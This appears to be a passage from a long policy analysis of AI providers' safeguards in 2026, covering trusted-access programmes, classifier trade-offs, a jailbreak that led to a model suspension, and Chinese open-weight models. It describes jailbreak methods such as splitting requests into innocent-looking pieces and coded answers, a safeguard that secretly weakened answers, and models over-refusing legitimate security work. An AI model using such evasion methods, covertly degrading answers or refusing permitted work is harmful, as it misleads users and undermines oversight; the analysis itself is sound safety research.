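Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded from the episode that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", as he told Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. His company's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them. In its official disclosure, the company was more cautious. It stated that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other companies to choose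 and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do, and wrote that "we're only making ourselves less competitive". Hugging Face's task supports his argument better than most tasks would, because reading the log of a past attack gives little help to an attacker. The argument is weaker for writing a new exploit, where a better American model could add to the harm that a Chinese one already makes possible.

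OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme within days, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended the same approach for the whole industry. He agreed that the safeguards gave competitors an opening, but he wanted American firms to control who gets which capabilities rather than remove the limits for everyone.

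### Security professionals and Chinese models

Some security professionals had already turned to the same models. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, collects several of their complaints. Chris Thompson, who runs the security firm RemoteThreat, thinks the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open models such as GLM. An employee of a smartphone component maker said the model stopped working as soon as it detected a security task, which made it nearly useless for finding flaws.

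Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, explained why researchers need help with exploiting flaws as well as finding them. A suspected vulnerability may be impossible to reach in practice or matter only in an unusual configuration. Researchers often can't tell how dangerous it is until they try to exploit it, and they need the exploit again to check that the repair works. Under a rule like Fable 5.1's, which allows the search but forbids the exploit, they get no help with either test.

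Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, accepts that such guardrails make sense in ordinary business use but calls them "a bug" when defenders are using the model. It objects that each refusal sends an analyst back to doing the work by hand, while the attacker loses no time.

Others were less bothered. Some use AI only for preparation, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and find the vulnerability themselves. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, said his colleagues mostly use commercial models for reverse engineering, which means working out how a program works without its source code. They prefer local models for finding bugs and writing exploits because they don't want the material to leave their own systems. An undisclosed vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

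Refusals are therefore only one reason to leave. GLM-5.2 rose quickly in OpenRouter's usage rankings, but it also cost less than the leading American models and nearly matched them at coding. The rankings don't distinguish customers who moved because of a refusal from those who moved for price or privacy. These interviews show that some professionals are dissatisfied, but not how many have left.

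The strongest organised protest targeted the US government rather than the companies. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that this took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research" (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

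### How trusted access works

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded mainly by checking the customer, so that the public limits can stay fairly strict. A typical application goes through these steps:

1. A person or organisation applies, proves its identity and describes its work.
2. The applicant accepts limits on how it may use the model. OpenAI also requires legal attestations, which are formal statements that the applicant can be held to.
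3. The provider decides which tier fits the work and removes only the safeguards that get in its way.
4. The provider monitors use and can require extra account security, such as a physical key for logging in.

Approval does not remove every limit. Both companies continue to forbid plainly malicious work such as ransomware and mass data theft. The main programmes offered these terms in August and September 2026:

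| Programme | Models | What approved users gain | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI Daybreak Blue** | General models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | No outer cybersecurity safeguards | The model's own trained refusals |
| **OpenAI Daybreak Red** | Specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber | Training that makes the model refuse less | Approved uses only, with monitoring |
| **Anthropic Cyber Verification Program** | Some Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos to follow | Weaker cybersecurity safeguards for defensive work | Bans on plainly malicious work |
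| **Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program** | Mythos 5.1 and some less capable models | Safeguards designed for professional research | All safeguards outside the life sciences |

Researchers told Antipov that vetted accounts still get inconsistent treatment. The same request may get a full answer one day, a shortened one the next and a refusal after that. This may disrupt an ongoing investigation nearly as much as a firm ban, because researchers can't plan around it.

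Anthropic keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests and study false positives. Customers with valuable secrets may refuse these terms. In September Anthropic announced a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account, runs automated checks there and leaves any human review to the customer by default. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention. Anthropic was responding to a complaint about privacy, which refusing fewer requests would not have addressed.

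### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its vetted cybersecurity programme, on 10 August. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders, whose work includes reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red is for people whose authorised work includes developing exploits or attacking systems to test them.

The models in OpenAI's access tiers differ widely in how often they respond to advanced attack requests, such as bypassing logins and chaining exploits together. In a test OpenAI wrote itself, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0% of these requests, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol. Blue access barely raises Sol's rate. The test doesn't measure whether the responses work.

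One example request was for a complete Mac program that gets past Apple's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can let someone into an account without a password, so criminals want such programs, and testers may need one to show that a company is vulnerable. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, although it was also a Red model. Sol also refused, with or without its outer safeguards.

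OpenAI says the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% addresses feedback from researchers whose requests the earlier model kept refusing. This is good evidence that complaints can lead a provider to relax its limits, because OpenAI deliberately trained the model to refuse less and said which group of users had asked for the change. But those users had already passed the checks, and OpenAI kept the public version of Sol strict.

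GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses less often than Sol, but it is not better at everything. It did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits and on a test of finding previously unknown ones. Sol did better on a test of finding and reporting flaws, and on a harder exploit test that limited each model to 300 steps. A defender with Blue access therefore gives up less than the completion rates suggest. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* describes the main change as compliance rather than intelligence.

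People can also use Daybreak's models without applying, because Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are allowed to build them into their own products and services. OpenAI can therefore sell permissive models widely while vetting only a few large partners. Those partners then have to judge who their customers are and what those customers are doing.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

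Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave a small group of selected partners access to Mythos models for defensive security, and added applications later. By June the project had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. When Fable 5 launched, these partners could move to Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Penn said then that there was no clear timeline for wider access.

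Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access to models with weaker safeguards. In September the programme offered only Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu describes applying and considers the programme similar to OpenAI's, in which Liu was already enrolled. Companies that want vulnerability scanning without open-ended access can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos but only searches a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review.

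The Life Sciences Verification Program covers the biology that Fable blocks. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. At that point Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so scientists elsewhere had to use Opus, however trustworthy they were. Anthropic was working with the government to admit organisations from other countries.

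Vetting is still the only way to get access. Mythos 5.2, a later version, is available to approved organisations through the verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It costs $16 per million input tokens and $80 per million output tokens, 60% more than Fable 5.1 did. Mythos 5.2 is newer as well as less restricted, so the higher price isn't only for permissiveness.

### Did competition cause the loosening?

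Some customers did look for alternatives to Claude. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*. Perla is well placed to notice this, but he also profits when customers use several providers, and he gave no numbers. Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as a response to customers' feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Because all three improved at once, a customer who came back in September might have returned for any of them.

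Anthropic also had a reason unrelated to its rivals to reduce fallbacks. Customers had little reason to pay more for Fable if its safeguards made it worse than the cheaper Opus models. Fable 5 launched at twice the price of the Opus models but scored 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Opus 5 scored 52.3%. Anthropic thinks its safeguards probably lowered Fable's scores. On the same test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, so the remaining safeguards may still lower Fable's score by about five points.

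Anthropic's promise at launch to narrow the biology safeguards explains the August update well. The update narrowed them two months later and kept the limits on dual-use research. Anthropic may still have been responding to competition, since a company may promise fewer refusals to avoid losing customers. But the promise rules out the idea that Anthropic meant to stay strict until complaints forced it to change.

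Anthropic clearly wanted scientists as customers. In August it offered 10,000 of them free or discounted subscriptions for a year (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026). It still didn't open Fable to the most sensitive work in professional biology. If keeping customers had been its overriding aim, that restriction would have been an obvious one to drop.

The permission to search for vulnerabilities is harder to explain by Anthropic's promise to block fewer harmless requests alone, because it changed which requests Anthropic counted as acceptable. Competition could have contributed even if no customers left, because Anthropic judges Fable's risk partly by what other available models can already do. GLM-5.2 had been out since mid-June, early enough to affect that judgement. Z.ai released the weights of its successor, GLM-5.3, only four days before Fable 5.1, which was probably too late,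 since the biology classifier took several weeks to rewrite and retrain.

Anthropic's internal records could show whether the loosening was mostly planned tuning or whether competition had a real effect. It was mostly planned tuning if Anthropic set accuracy targets in June and released each update once a classifier met them. Competition had a real effect if Anthropic brought an update forward after losing customers, or accepted that its classifiers would miss more harmful requests than planned. The published percentages can't settle the question because they cover only interventions, and both explanations predict fewer of those.

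Comparing the two fields could help outsiders tell whether competition or planned tuning explains looser limits. If competition is the cause, Anthropic should loosen its cybersecurity limits soon after a strong new rival appears in that field, but leave its biology limits unchanged. If the tuning was planned, changes should follow progress on each classifier, whatever rivals release. The summer of 2026 is a poor test because too much happened at once, including a government order and a new jailbreak, and because biology limits loosened first even though the loudest professional complaints were about security.

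Routing companies such as Perla's could also check whether customers who ran into many fallbacks in July moved their work elsewhere, and whether they returned after 1 September. The strongest evidence would come from customers who moved only their security work and brought it back once Fable could search for vulnerabilities, because a lower price would have affected their other work too.

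## How much robustness can one firm afford?

A provider can make its safeguards harder to get past by blocking more requests that look slightly suspicious. But nearly all of those requests are harmless, and some of the people who sent them will switch to a rival. How much robustness a firm can afford therefore depends on how well its classifiers tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

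### Detection and false positives

Suppose a classifier scores every request for how dangerous it looks and blocks anything above a cutoff, t. Assume the scores of harmless requests follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of harmful requests follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean, d. Because the curves overlap, every cutoff blocks some harmless requests and lets some harmful ones through.

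Let Φ(x) be the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The classifier blocks a share f = 1 − Φ(t) of the harmless requests, so t = −Φ⁻¹(f). Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and gives the point on the curve that has a particular share below it. The classifier stops a harmful request with probability Φ(d − t). Replacing t gives:

detection = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f))

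Detection is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks, and f is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The separation, d, is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, in standard deviations. A firm can change f immediately by moving the cutoff, but it has to build a better classifier to raise d.

If a firm's classifier screens 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and d is 3 and f is 5%, then Φ⁻¹(f) is −1.645 and detection is Φ(1.355), or about 91%. The classifier stops about 91 of the harmful requests and blocks about 500,000 harmless ones. If competition then forces the firm to cut f to 0.5%, the classifier blocks about 50,000 harmless requests but stops only about 66 harmful ones.

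| Separation (d) | False-positive rate (f) | Harmful requests stopped, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 91 | 500,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 66 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 92 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 76 | 5,000 |

Raising d from 3 to 4 makes up for the whole loss. The firm stops 92 harmful requests, slightly more than at the start, with a tenth of the false positives.

Harmful requests are so rare in this example that almost every block is a mistake. With d at 3 and f at 0.5%, the classifier blocks about 760 harmless requests for each harmful one. A single block is very weak evidence that a customer is an attacker, and a firm that banned customers after one block would lose many honest ones.

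### Where a firm would set the cutoff

When d is 3, cutting f from 5% to 0.5% lets through 450,000 more harmless requests and about 25 more harmful ones, or about 18,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. The change is worthwhile for the firm if letting one harmful request through harms it less than mistakenly blocking 18,000 harmless ones.

The firm does best at the cutoff where moving it slightly further would cost as much as it saves. In this model, that cutoff is:

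t = d/2 + ln(R)/d

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and R is the number of harmless requests times the cost of blocking one, divided by the number of harmful requests times the cost of missing one.

Suppose missing a harmful request costs the firm 10,000 times as much as blocking a harmless one. There are about 100,000 harmless requests for every harmful one, so R is 100,000/10,000, or 10. With d at 3, the best cutoff is about 2.27, which blocks 1.2% of harmless requests and stops 77% of harmful ones. Then a permissive rival appears, blocked customers start to leave, and each mistaken block costs ten times as much. R rises to 100, and the best cutoff now blocks only 0.12% of harmless requests and stops 49% of harmful ones.

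Competition can therefore make a firm less robust even if the firm still forbids the same things. But if the firm could raise d to 4, its best choice would be to stop 80 harmful requests and block 0.08% of harmless ones. It would then be more robust than before the rival arrived, with fewer false positives.

A firm can also make each mistaken block less costly by offering fallbacks and trusted access. Both lower R, so the firm can afford to block more.

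Like the two-firm model, the formula leaves out harm to outsiders, so even a firm with no rivals may stop fewer harmful requests than would be best for everyone.

False-positive rates can also vary widely between customers. A security engineer's harmless questions are much harder to distinguish from an attacker's than a novelist's are, so d is lower for the engineer's work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that Claude Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 100% of ProgramBench, a software benchmark, although fallbacks were rare in ordinary use. A firm could have a low average false-positive rate and still lose nearly all its customers in one profession.

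### Attackers who adapt

So far d has been the same for every harmful request. But an attacker can look for wording that makes a harmful request score more like a harmless one. This lowers d for that attacker and leaves everyone else's scores unchanged.

Suppose a jailbreak cuts d from 4 to 2. With f at 0.5%, the classifier's detection rate falls from 92% to 28%. With f at 5%, it falls from 99% to 64%. The stricter 5% setting catches only 7 percentage points more of the original requests, but more than twice as many of the disguised ones. This is the reasoning behind Anthropic's safety margin, and it explains why a firm might block many harmless requests even when its classifier does well on ordinary tests.

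How well a safeguard protects also depends on how many answers an attacker needs. If each harmful question has an 8% chance of getting through, an attacker who needs answers to five unrelated questions has about one chance in 300,000 of getting them all at the first attempt. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection, because a method that works for one question will probably work for the others. The companies' tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, since a narrow one may do little for an attacker with a long project.

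### Classifiers have become much cheaper to run

In early 2025, strong protection still had noticeable drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers started with a constitution, like the one behind Fable 5's biology classifier. It allowed the model to explain the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model then wrote thousands of examples of allowed and forbidden content, which the researchers used to train two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other checked the answer as the protected model wrote it and could stop it partway.

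The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, it refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. If all the added refusals were mistakes, these results correspond to a d of a little over 4. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested a different version,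 so the research doesn't show that one system both resisted those attacks and added so few refusals.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers had found ways round the older design. Some split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and others got the model to answer in coded language. These tricks made the model less useful to the attackers. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one such trick and to 32.3% with another. A jailbreak that gets past the classifier may therefore still give a poor answer, although the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce the model's performance less.

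The new design uses a two-stage check like the one Anthropic later applied to Claude Opus 5. A probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads the question and answer together, and the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a break as serious if one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

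| Design | Added computing (older design = 100) | Serious breaks per million attack attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

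The newest design adds far less computing than the older one. If the older design added about as much as the 2025 system did, the newest adds less than 1%, so a firm that runs it would hardly need to charge more than a rival with no classifiers.

Most of the fall in refusals must have come from something other than the new design, such as better training data, a different cutoff or a change in the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

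The evidence on robustness is also thin. Testers attacked the newest design about 198,000 times over 1,736 hours and found one serious break. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four on average, but there was still roughly a one in nine chance of finding one or none. No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found some for the version without a probe, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

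These results also come from an area where false positives are relatively easy to avoid, because few customers have an innocent reason to ask how to scale up a nerve agent. In cybersecurity, where many requests are dual-use, an equally well-built classifier will have a much lower d, and the firm will have to block more legitimate requests or let through more harmful ones.

### What the 2026 system cards add

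Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 confirms that the company prioritized robustness over precision to launch sooner. In the month before launch, it also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards, according to Anthropic's account of the redeployment.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. If an hour costs $1 to $2, that comes to roughly $1 million. OpenAI can easily afford this, but a start-up that rents out altered models probably can't.

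Research and testing of this kind cost about the same however many customers a firm has, but the cost of false positives grows with every customer. Large firms therefore have an advantage in raising d, and can respond to a permissive rival with better classifiers as well as looser cutoffs. A small firm that wants to be robust is more likely to need to block a lot of requests.

Three months after Fable 5, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 that the new model's cybersecurity safeguards were about as robust as Fable 5's and produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. The September update therefore did more than undo the stricter July classifier. The new safeguards still intervene more often than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

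To test robustness, Anthropic had another model attack Fable 5.1. The attacker could send up to 400 messages per task, learned when the safeguards had blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point and try something else. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Fewer false positives at the same robustness would normally mean d has risen, but some of the drop in false positives came from the decision to allow searches for vulnerabilities.

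The outside tests were fairly short. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask Fable 5.1 for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use pieces of information, and got useful answers to two of the dual-use requests. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

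But Anthropic also describes four sessions in which Trajectory's testers ended up with a working exploit. They split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and used a less capable model for the critical steps. In the formula, a request that looks exactly like a harmless one has a d of 0, so detection is Φ(Φ⁻¹(f)), which equals f. A classifier that blocks 5% of honest users will stop 5% of these requests, and the firm can't improve that tradeoff by moving the cutoff.

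Monitoring a whole account may help, since several harmless requests can look suspicious together. But a company can't see what its users ask another company's model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. If so, Fable 5.1 added little in these sessions. A permissive model elsewhere can still limit how much protection one firm's safeguards provide, even if no customers switch.

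Anthropic's results for ordinary questions show the same trade-off without any jailbreaks. The company tested Fable 5.1 without its classifiers, using clearly harmful and clearly harmless questions on sensitive subjects:

| Model and setting | Harmful questions handled safely | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, no added instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, with Claude.ai's instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |
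| Fable 5, with Claude.ai's instructions | 99.54% | 0.59% |

Adding the written instructions that Claude.ai gives the model cut harmful answers from about 5.3% to 0.5%, but the model then refused about one harmless question in 300. Fable 5.1 also refused about 40% fewer harmless questions than Fable 5 while giving practically the same protection. It had become better at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, at least when nobody was trying to disguise them.

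### Visible and hidden safeguards

A firm can also keep attackers from learning what its safeguards catch. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard of this kind, aimed at people using the model to build rival AI systems. If Fable 5 detected a request about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

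The reaction was angry, even among some people who usually agree with Anthropic about safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use the model for its own AI research while holding others back.

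Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. In its apps, a flagged request now triggers the same visible fallback as one about biology. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal and a category explaining it, unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also told Goldman that "users may experience more false positives" as it adjusted the classifiers to new threats.

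Visible safeguards are easier to probe, which is probably one reason to expect more false positives from them. An attacker who sees a notice knows the last attempt failed and can keep rewording the request until the notice stops appearing. With a hidden safeguard, the attacker has to work out whether an answer is bad because the safeguard weakened it or because the model made a mistake.

Suppose this feedback lowers d for attackers from 4 to 3.5. To keep stopping 92% of their requests, the firm has to raise f from 0.5% to about 1.9%. In the example with 10 million requests, the firm would block about 190,000 harmless ones instead of 50,000.

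The secrecy harms honest users, however. A researcher who gets a visible refusal loses some time, while one who gets a weakened answer may build a month's work on it. The researcher also can't avoid a block by switching to a rival without knowing the block exists. A hidden false positive therefore does the firm much less harm than a visible one, at least until people find out, and the firm has less reason to reduce its mistakes. Once people find out, every customer who gets a disappointing answer has a reason to suspect the safeguards. Anthropic gave up little by making this safeguard visible, since it affected only 0.03% of traffic.

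### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic soon learned how much damage a jailbreak could do to a provider. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

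The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the government's security concern.

Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow. Nobody had found a universal one in thousands of hours of testing before and around the launch. Anthropic argued that no provider could currently prevent every jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical evidence.

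Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little help. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it did so while reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, who could have disputed the results.

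The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic had justified releasing such a capable model by citing the strength of its safeguards, and outsiders had made the model do something those safeguards were meant to block. In the first days, officials could not easily know whether the same method would reveal anything worse. But that is a stronger argument for a brief pause than for one of nearly three weeks.

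The security researchers' open letter, led by Alex Stamos, repeated much of Anthropic's case. When SC Media reported on it, the letter had 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They warned that Chinese open-weight models were just months behind and asked the government to restrict models only as far as public safety required. Virginia Business reported that senior Anthropic staff were due to meet Commerce Department officials the day after the letter came out.

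Two critics found the letter inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos's full abilities anyway. The letter's argument holds only if Fable 5 is good enough that defenders suffer without it, yet ordinary enough that attackers gain little from it. Both could be true if defenders mainly benefit from its speed at routine work.

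The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with the new classifier. Poireault (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how it would do against a new technique. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If they were right about the old ones, even very robust safeguards weren't enough to keep the model on sale.

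Anthropic hasn't published what the suspension cost. Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, so at a steady rate of sales the model would lose about 5% of its annual revenue, less whatever customers spent on Anthropic's other models in the meantime. A firm that expected one such suspension a year could afford to lose up to 5% of the model's sales to over-refusals if they reliably prevented the suspension. That loss is large compared with the cost of running a classifier, and the risk of suspension gives a firm a reason to resist competitive pressure to be more permissive.

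Other companies were also affected. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly over similar cybersecurity concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI didn't want such requests to become the long-term default. If a jailbreak of one firm's model can delay a competitor's release, that firm bears only part of the harm, and the large firms share an interest in each other's robustness.

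The order also gave providers an awkward incentive to permit behaviour they might fail to block. GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak and stayed on the market, while Fable 5 was in trouble because Anthropic had tried to block the behaviour and failed. By September, Anthropic itself was letting every Fable 5.1 user search source code for vulnerabilities, which covers much of what the Amazon researchers had obtained.

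Anthropic has proposed a way to make penalties more predictable. Its draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each level several times as serious as the one below. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools would rate 0, whatever its other scores.

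By Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably rate at or near 0, so Anthropic clearly stands to benefit if governments adopt the scale. But any provider would find it easier to decide how many harmless requests to block if it knew which jailbreaks could lead to a suspension. In June Anthropic had no such rule, and it got Fable 5 back on sale with a classifier that blocked more of its customers' ordinary coding requests.

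## Are strict safeguards worth keeping when a rival has none?

Strict safeguards can still prevent harm after a laxer rival appears, because the rival's model is usually weaker and some attackers can't or won't switch to it. In cybersecurity, though, they probably delay attackers by only about half a year, until open-weight models catch up. The argument for dropping them, known as the marginal-risk argument, is that a refusal only burdens honest users when attackers can use a comparable model elsewhere.

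SecureWorld's *Alert* applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos in the summer of 2026, arguing that Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 had changed the whole case for keeping Mythos restricted. The argument holds if its premises are completely true, but each may be only partly true.

When a strict firm refuses a group of attackers, some may switch to another model. If a fraction a of the group get another model working, and they do q times as much harm with it as they would have done with the strict firm's model, the refusals prevent a fraction 1 − aq of the harm. If everyone switches to an equally good model, a and q are both 1 and the refusals prevent nothing. If 70% switch and do 80% as much harm, the refusals prevent 44% of it. In that case, safeguards that stop only nine attempts in ten would still prevent about 40%.

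### How capable is GLM-5.3?

GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, is the best test of the argument so far. Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks because of its hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, then beat GLM-5.2 in CAISI's ExploitBench tests. ExploitBench divides the work of building an exploit into milestones and counts the tasks in which a model reaches each one. On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, a result that Fasano and colleagues cite in their analysis for Anthropic. The leading open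 model therefore changed twice between June and September.

Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular, a security research firm, tested the officially released GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. It never completed the other ten, and completing a scenario at least once doesn't show how reliably it could do so again.

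Irregular had seen the same kind of progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Some of GLM-5.3's test scores may overstate its ability. In a separate test, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model might do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. But Irregular had found the same behaviour in closed models, so memorisation probably distorts the scores more than the comparison between open and closed models.

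Fasano and colleagues compare GLM-5.3 to Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April, because both can build complete exploits on their own, but that doesn't mean the two are equally good. Judging by all these tests, GLM-5.3 is comparable to closed models several months older, but not to the best closed models of autumn 2026.

### GLM-5.3's safeguards

Z.ai did try to limit misuse. Baptista and Chen report that the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It meant these safeguards to allow bug fixing, teaching and authorised testing. Z.ai also spent the two-week delay evaluating the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

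Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 gets only the trained refusals, which proved weak. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that it can also help defenders.

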